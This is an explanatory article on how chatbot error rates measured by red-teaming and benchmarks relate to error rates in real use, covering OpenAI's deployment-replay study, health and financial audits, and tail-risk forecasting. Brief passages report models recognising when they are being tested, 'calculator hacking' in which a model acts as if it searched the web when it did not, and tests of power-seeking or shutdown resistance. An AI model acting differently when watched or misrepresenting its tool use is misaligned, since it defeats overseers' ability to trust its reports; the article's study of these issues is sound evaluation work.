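Developers can avoid reweighting by testing a new model on a random sample of past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of those named in the paper concern safety, such as hate and sexual content, but one is fabricated facts. After the release, they graded the new model's real replies in the same way and compared the rates with those from before the release.

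Williams and colleagues compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

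Thirteen is a small number of cases. A simpler method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well across all 20 categories. Replaying conversations did better mainly in the categories where the rate changed a lot.

The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

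To find out why, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release, so that only the test environment differed from real use. Most of the largest errors remained. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A factual campaign with perfectly representative questions could therefore still give a misleading rate if its search tool behaves differently from the product's.

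The sample also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers and all conversations with attached files, so it can't show how the model handles a patient's uploaded test results.

Testing also differs from use because models can often recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions were one clue. If a model answers more carefully when it recognizes a test, a red-teaming campaign will underestimate its errors in use.

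Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its ChatGPT conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, though the result covers only OpenAI's models.

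### Improvements that do not carry over

In the invented campaign, suppose a developer halves the errors on false-premise questions and changes nothing else. The campaign rate falls by 35%, from 28.4% to 18.4%, and the rate in use falls by 11%, from 4.4% to 3.9%. Halving the errors on ordinary questions instead would help users more, cutting the rate in use by 20%, but it would cut the campaign rate by less than 1%.

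The two rates can move in opposite directions. Training a model to challenge false premises might also make it "correct" accurate statements from users. If its error rate on ordinary questions rose from 2% to 3% as a result, the rate in the campaign would still fall by about 35%, while the rate in use would rise from 4.4% to 4.8%.

Something similar happened with some of OpenAI's safety measures. The table shows four of the 27 comparisons that Williams and colleagues made between successive models.

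| Category | Models | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 4.1% to 2.1% | 19.7 to 24.9 |

Non-violent wrongdoing disappeared on the challenging prompts but fell by only 14% in real use. Sexual content and violent wrongdoing became less common on the challenging prompts but more common in real use. The replayed conversations didn't predict these two increases either, so the choice of prompts can't fully explain the mismatch.

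A relative improvement carries over to ordinary use if errors fall by the same proportion on every type of question, because the mix of questions then makes no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's similar gains on all three of OpenAI's factual prompt sets are therefore reassuring. A large improvement on a single difficult set is much weaker evidence that users will get fewer wrong answers.

### When testers find no errors

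A clean result on random questions limits how high the error rate can be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If testers ask n random questions and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 questions without an error, the upper limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

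Small tests can easily miss uncommon errors. Williams and colleagues report that their grader found fabricated facts in 267.7 of every 100,000 real replies by GPT-5.2. Random samples of 1,000 replies would contain an average of 2.7 such cases, but about 7% of the samples would contain none.

The limit also assumes that the grader catches every error. If it misses one in five, the limit after 300 apparently clean answers rises from 1% to 1.25%.

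Williams and colleagues used similar reasoning when they searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. The formula would give a limit of about 0.0004%, but they claimed to detect only behaviours that occur at least 0.003% of the time. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

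Testers can't calculate such a limit from questions they picked themselves, because the formula applies only to questions drawn at random from what users ask. If a team asks 300 questions about common painkillers and finds no errors, the model could still be wrong about every blood thinner.

A clean result on hard questions gives some reassurance, but only about the kinds of question the testers thought of. OpenAI's challenging prompts on extremism produced no failures from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. In real use, however, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2.

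### Asking the same question again

A chatbot's wording is partly random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. For the benchmark in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including factuality, timeliness and consistency. The chatbots were reliably accurate on many of the questions, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones.

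Other answers changed from day to day. The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark. Full Fact asked them when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several of them said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. A tester who asked only once would have recorded a pass or a failure and missed the inconsistency.

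A chatbot's answers can change by chance or because the pages it can find have changed. On 4 August, Gemini gave a figure of 12,210 for the migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. TRT Haber explains that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. Gemini could not have made this mistake before the total for 1 August appeared. Testers can separate chance from changed sources by asking each question several times on one day and again some weeks later.

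Twenty-two questions a day for 70 days produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but these are not 1,540 independent pieces of evidence. A model that doesn't know the current rate of asylum support will probably get it wrong again tomorrow. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. For *k* questions asked *m* times each, it is

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0, all 1,540 answers count separately, and if it is 1, they are worth no more than 22. With a correlation of 0.6, which is only an illustration, they are worth about 36 different questions. Full Fact also chose its questions instead of drawing them at random from what people ask, so a larger effective sample still wouldn't give an error rate in use.

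The 3/*n* limit shows the same problem. If a model answers one question correctly 300 times in a row, its error rate on that question is probably below 1%, but testers learn almost nothing about any other question. Testers who can grade 1,000 answers and want an overall error rate should therefore ask 1,000 different questions once each.

Repeating questions helps show what kind of errors a model makes. A model that always fails the same 10% of questions has the same error rate as one that fails every question 10% of the time. But a user can catch only the second model's mistakes by asking again, and has a good chance of doing so.

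### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some errors are so dangerous that a hospital would want to know about them even if they are too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use repeated answers to estimate how bad the worst question will be in a much larger set. Applied to factual errors, their method would work like this:

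1. Draw test questions at random from the same source as the questions users will ask.
2. Estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a dangerous false answer to each question, for example by asking it many times.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the relation between each score and the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed it.
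5. Extend the line to find the score that one question in 10,000, or one in 100,000, would exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. If the line continues, it gives these forecasts:

| Share of questions | Failure probability that these questions reach or exceed |
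|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) |

A test that asked each of the 1,000 questions once would probably show few errors or none. According to the forecast, 100,000 questions from users will probably include one that the model gets dangerously wrong in about one of every eight attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Claude models that are now outdated. They used samples of up to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake. The forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would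 seek power or resist being shut down.

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions users ask, so selecting them adversarially would invalidate it. It also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be much too low if the test omits a rare kind of question that users ask. In their test on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, the forecast probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word was too low for all 11 models.

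Neither paper tests factual errors, and no published work appears to have applied the method to them. Step 2 would be the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model, but a false answer about warfarin can take thousands of forms. Repeated sampling would avoid this problem, but every answer would need grading. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked them by searching for keywords, but no keyword identifies a false statement. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of correct answers would also make every question appear to fail at least 3% of the time, which would hide the small probabilities that the forecast depends on.

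*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of answers needed by sampling from a version of the model altered to be unsafe, then correcting for the alteration. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the paper also concerns harmful output. For factual errors, multiple-choice questions would be an easier place to start, because a developer can read the probability of each wrong option directly from the model.

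The error rate in use is the average of *p* over all the questions users ask, so even an accurate forecast of the worst question wouldn't give it. One question in 100,000 with a 13% chance of a fatal answer adds almost nothing to that average. A hospital would need the forecast to decide whether the model is safe to use, and a random sample of real questions to learn how often its answers are wrong.

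## What published tests show about errors in real use

In April 2026 the journal *BMJ Open* published an audit in which five chatbots gave "problematic" answers to about half of the health questions they received. In September the British software company Saturn reported that chatbots got financial questions wrong 57% of the time. Neither figure measures how often chatbots make errors in real use, although headlines presented both as the chance of getting bad advice. The health figure is high largely because of which questions were asked, while the way answers were graded largely explains the financial figure.

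### A health audit designed to strain chatbots

Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California and his colleagues wrote ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek all 50 questions, and two experts in each subject rated the answers. According to HealthDay (2026), the experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

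The researchers chose these subjects because misinformation is common in them. In the abstract, reproduced by the British charity Patient Safety Learning (2026), they call their method "adversarial-like" and say they designed the prompts to "strain models toward misinformation or contraindicated advice". (Contraindicated advice could harm the particular patient who receives it.) The audit was therefore a factual red-teaming campaign, and it shows how well chatbots resist this kind of pressure. Estimating an error rate in real use from its result would require weighting the questions by how often people ask them, and nobody has published those figures.

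"Problematic" also covers more than false statements. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes much of the chatbots' information as inaccurate and incomplete. An answer that accurately described a stem-cell treatment but left out its main risk might well count as problematic.

The models were already old when the audit appeared. PsyPost lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and a November 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5. The results are therefore weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

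The results are also weak evidence of which of the five chatbots was best. Xing reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's, which leaves an average of 44% for Gemini and DeepSeek. With 50 answers from each chatbot, the gap between 58% and 44% is seven answers and could be due to chance. The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions.

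Tiller and his colleagues also asked the chatbots for scientific references, and none reliably produced a fully accurate list. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Chatbots draw their scientific content mostly from publicly available articles, which make up only 30–50% of published studies.

Newer models still fabricate references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated 18.2% to 50.0% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated 10.0% to 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

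### How the press reported the audit

CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, ran the headline *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, which makes the result sound like a rate for medical questions in general. BMJ Future Health wrote of "clear evidence based questions", which indicates that the questions had established answers but not that the researchers had designed them to be difficult. Daily Sabah did explain, in *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*, that the questions were meant to push the chatbots towards misleading advice, and Xing called the audit a stress test.

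The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) made the result sound milder in one respect. It reported that Tiller considered one in five of the wrong answers dangerous, which would be about 25 answers. The figure appears to come from the 49 answers that the experts rated highly problematic, which were 19.6% of *all* answers but about two in five of the 124 problematic ones.

Tests with less adversarial questions give some idea of how much the prompts mattered. The rosacea paper cites a study in which Draelos and others evaluated four chatbots on questions from patients seeking medical advice. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* tested five chatbots with a preset list of questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes.

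| Test | Questions | Problematic answers | Most serious category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* audit | Designed to strain the models | 49.6% | 19.6% highly problematic |
| Draelos and others | Patients' requests for advice | 21.6% to 43.2%, depending on the chatbot | 5% to 13% unsafe |
| Diabetic nerve pain | Preset, on one condition | Not comparable | 9.3% unsafe or potentially unsafe |

Serious failures were less common in the two tests that did not try to provoke them, though the highest rate that Draelos and others found, 13%, is still about two-thirds of the audit's rate. The tests differ in their models, subjects and definitions, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. The researchers classed only six of the 28 unsafe answers about nerve pain as major, so this narrower definition lowers the rate to 2% of all 300 answers.

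Even so, failures were not rare when the questions were less adversarial. Between one in twenty and one in seven answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot, and a hospital would find either rate alarming. Draelos and others tested models from the GPT-4o period, so their figures may be too high for current chatbots.

### Why 57% of financial answers failed

Saturn's headline result comes from its report *Artificial Authority* (2026), on whether people should trust AI for financial advice. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, Saturn commissioned the study in July 2026 and had it run by an experienced paraplanner, someone who researches and prepares recommendations for financial advisers.

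The paraplanner asked each of 18 models the same 121 questions five times. The questions covered British pensions, tax, mortgages, student loans and debt. The headline figures exclude one model that its developer had since retired, so they are based on 10,285 answers (17 models × 121 questions × 5 repetitions).

Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Under this rule, an answer with one omission fails, as does an answer with an invented tax allowance.

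A model that gets most required points right can still fail most questions. If it has a 90% chance of getting each point right, and the points are independent, its chance of passing a question that requires *k* points is 0.9ᵏ. The table compares this hypothetical model's results with Saturn's.

| Required points per question | Invented model's pass rate | A similar rate in Saturn's results |
|---|---|---|
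| 6 | 53% | 54% on the easiest questions |
| 8 | 43% | 43% overall |
| 20 | 12% | 12% on hard questions |

This example uses eight points because that number fits Saturn's rates, so the match is not evidence that models get 90% of the points right. It does show that answers can be mostly correct and still fail 57% of the time. Someone planning a pension may still need all eight points, since a saver who misses one deadline can lose money even if the rest of the advice was good. The strict rule is therefore a reasonable test of whether advice is complete, but a poor measure of how often chatbots state something false.

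Randall also gives the share of failures of several types. Multiplying each share by 57% gives its share of all answers.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Fabricated rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
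| All other types | 36.1% | 20.6% |
| Total | 100% | 57% |

At least 55% of the failures were omissions. Fabricated rules and outdated guidance, which are clearly factual errors, affected about 5% of all answers. The remaining types probably include both false statements and omissions, because Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* mentions both calculation errors and missing risk warnings. If these remaining failures were all false statements, about 25% of answers would contain a factual error. The true share is probably between 5% and 25%, though it could be higher if answers that Saturn classed as incomplete also contained false statements.

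Saturn's examples include both kinds of failure. Claude told a graduate that she could stop repaying her student loan if she moved abroad, but no such rule exists. A Gemini model told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect his credit score, although it could. A reader would probably believe either answer.

Another model advised someone to pay off the debts with the highest interest rates first, without mentioning that unpaid rent or council tax could lead to eviction or a visit from bailiffs. The advice is sound for a person with three credit cards but dangerous for someone behind on the rent. Whether the answer is false or merely incomplete depends on what the user had told the model, as it does with a drug dose that is right only for adults.

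### What a different mix of financial questions would change

Saturn's hard questions combined several tax rules and required precise figures, and the models failed 88% of them. Few people ask questions that complicated. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes people on tight budgets who asked chatbots how to make their money go further. The chatbots suggested steps such as buying store-brand cereal, and advice that simple is unlikely to contain a factual error.

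But the mix of questions can't explain most of Saturn's result. Under Saturn's grading rule, the models failed 57% of all questions and 46% of the easiest ones, which concerned general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. Changing the rule to count only false statements would have a much larger effect than limiting the test to easy questions, lowering the overall failure rate to 25% or less if the breakdown above is right.

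The average failure rate also depends on which models are tested. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. Those rates imply that the 57% average covers about ten free models and seven paid ones, all weighted equally regardless of how many people use them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model, failed 82% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, a paid one, failed 39%. The average therefore doesn't measure how often users overall encounter failures, and someone who uses only one chatbot needs the failure rate for that chatbot.

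Saturn's public summary does not explain how the company chose the 121 questions. The test is also limited by being British. Mint warns its Indian readers that the results are not direct evidence about Indian questions, although it says there is little reason to expect better results on them.

The consumer organisation Which? used a more transparent method. It asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common personal finance questions taken from search trends. Search trends are a better guide to what people ask than an expert's judgement, though people may ask a chatbot longer and more personal questions than they type into a search engine. Fifteen questions are too few to rank the tools.

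Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for clients. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported in July that the company planned to launch a new product for those firms in September, the same month it published the study. This interest is a reason to have someone else check the questions and marking criteria, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

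Most of the coverage dropped the distinction between wrong and incomplete answers. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) says that models "give wrong answers" at that rate, and the headline of Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* says that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. Randall's headline also calls the answers wrong, but his first sentence calls them "incorrect or incomplete". Mint explained the strict standard before giving any results.

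### Measurements on ordinary conversations

OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT, which is data that Tiller and Saturn lacked. It tests models on prompts that represent ordinary conversations, as well as on deliberately difficult ones.

Williams and colleagues published the clearest figure on errors in real use. Their grader found fabricated facts in about 0.27% of GPT-5.2's real replies. Saturn's failure rate is more than 200 times as high.

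The two figures can both be right. OpenAI's rate is a share of all replies, including poems and rewritten emails. If only one reply in ten made factual claims that mattered, and all the fabrications were in those replies, the rate among them would be 2.7%. If the grader also missed half of the fabrications, the rate would be 5.4%, close to Saturn's 5% for fabricated rules and outdated guidance. These assumptions are invented, but they show how much the rate depends on which replies are counted.

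The true rate could also be lower than 0.27%. If the grader wrongly flagged one error-free reply in 400, false alarms would account for almost all of that figure.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check the grader's work. The conversations are private for good reason, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, but an independent pharmacist can't regrade the answers without seeing them. OpenAI also chooses which error rates to publish and benefits from low ones, just as Saturn benefits from high ones. An outside auditor could check the grading on a random sample of conversations without publishing them.

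An error rate for all conversations can also hide a much higher rate for medicine. If 2% of factual replies were about medicines and 10% of those were false, compared with 1% of the rest, the overall error rate would be 1.18%. Removing every error about medicines would matter greatly to patients but lower the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the errors could do.

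To measure errors in real use, a hospital would need a random sample of health conversations, with clinicians grading the errors for likely harm. No company appears to have published such a measurement.

### When people ask for themselves

Researchers without access to real conversations can ask people to write their own prompts. Taha Choukhmane of the MIT Sloan School of Management and his co-authors had 1,000 adults write prompts asking an AI model for financial advice, then simulated what would happen over a lifetime to people who followed the advice.

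Michigan Public reports that the financial advice was broadly good. It tended to push people to save more, invest more in shares and take less risk as they grew older. According to MIT Sloan (2026), prompts from people with more financial knowledge or experience of AI led to higher simulated wealth. Prompts written by men did too, and they tended to produce more aggressive investment recommendations.

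These results are more favourable than Saturn's, partly because the two studies measure different things. A model can give good general advice about saving and still get the rules on pension withdrawals wrong. Unlike an error count, a simulation of lifetime wealth weights advice by its consequences, but it may miss a false statement that costs one saver £17,500 in tax.

An expert who writes a test question usually includes the facts that a good answer depends on, so the test measures how the model performs for someone who knows what to mention. Someone who knows less may leave out a fact that changes the answer. Red-teamers could measure the effect of this difference by collecting prompts from several groups of users and reporting the error rate for each.

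In a randomised study at the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever source they would normally use. The models usually named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the scenario directly. People using the same models named one much less often, and no more often than the control group.

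The models in that study are now outdated, but newer ones also depend on patients to describe their symptoms well and interpret the answers correctly. A patient who picks the wrong condition from a correct list of possibilities ends up with a false belief, even though no answer contained a factual error. Readers also sometimes recognise a false answer and ignore it. The error rate in use counts false answers, so it can be higher or lower than the share of people who are misinformed.

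In the pilot of its ARIA programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the same applications in three ways: model testing, red-teaming, and field testing, in which people use the system themselves. Most of the comparisons above are weak because the tests differ in their models, questions and grading. Testing the same application in all three ways removes at least the difference in models.

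With enough such comparisons, researchers could learn how red-teaming results relate to failures in use. If red-teamers made a medical chatbot fail in 40% of attempts and users met the same kind of failure in 2% of conversations, a similar chatbot with a 40% red-teaming result might be expected to fail in about 2% of conversations too. This relationship would no longer hold if a developer fixed only the failures the red team had found.

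### Counting incidents

Some false answers become public because they cause trouble. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of court cases in which someone filed material with citations that an AI system had invented. Each entry is an error from real use that the person filing missed and that reached a court, which is more direct evidence of such errors than any test can provide. The cases also show that professionals don't always catch a chatbot's mistakes.

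A count of bad filings can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. A thousand bad filings would be 1% of 100,000 but 0.01% of ten million. The count could grow because models are inventing more cases, because more people are using them, or because judges and opposing lawyers are checking citations more carefully. It could rise even while models improved, if use grew faster than the error rate fell.

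The entries are also a biased sample of legal errors. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. It takes a careful reader to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument, as with *Gideon* in the eviction dispute, so that kind of error may never be recorded. Incident counts, like the errors that ChatGPT users flag, include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

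Surveys of organisations have a similar problem. Randall mentions a warning from Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams, that most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error. If one document in 1,000 contained such an error, and the errors were independent, a firm that sent 1,000 documents would have a 63% chance of sending at least one. The claim about most firms could therefore be true whether the error rate per document is very low or high.

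### Ranking the evidence

For someone who wants to know the error rate in use, the evidence ranks roughly as follows, from most to least informative:

1. **Random samples of real conversations.** They are the only evidence here that measures the rate directly. OpenAI's figures cover one company's product, mix all subjects together and rest on a grader that outsiders can't check.
2. **Questions taken from what people ask, with independent grading.** The study by Draelos and others and the test by Which? belong here. They can estimate an error rate within one field, but the questions may not match the mix in use, and the samples are usually small.
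3. **Prompts that people write for a study.** These show how much the answers depend on who is asking. The MIT and Oxford studies measured wealth and decisions instead of false statements, so neither gives an error rate, and people may write differently when the problem isn't their own.
4. **Realistic questions written by experts.** Saturn's test shows where current models fail on British financial rules. Its headline rate depends so much on the marking scheme that the breakdown by type of failure is more useful.
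5. **Adversarial audits.** The *BMJ Open* audit shows that chatbots could be led into bad health advice in early 2025. Its percentage can't be converted into a rate for ordinary users without data that nobody has published.
6. **Incident counts.** They have no denominator and so give no rate at all.

OpenAI's samples and the independent studies rank close together at the top. OpenAI's samples have better questions, but the independent studies have graders with less reason to be lenient. A patient would probably learn more from a test with patients' questions and named experts, even one with only a few hundred answers, than from a company's average over every subject. A regulator who could inspect the company's sample would have good reason to prefer it.

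The order would be different for other purposes. Incident counts rank last as a guide to frequency, but they are the best evidence that false answers get past professional checks. Adversarial audits need few resources to find failures that a random sample of a few thousand conversations would miss.
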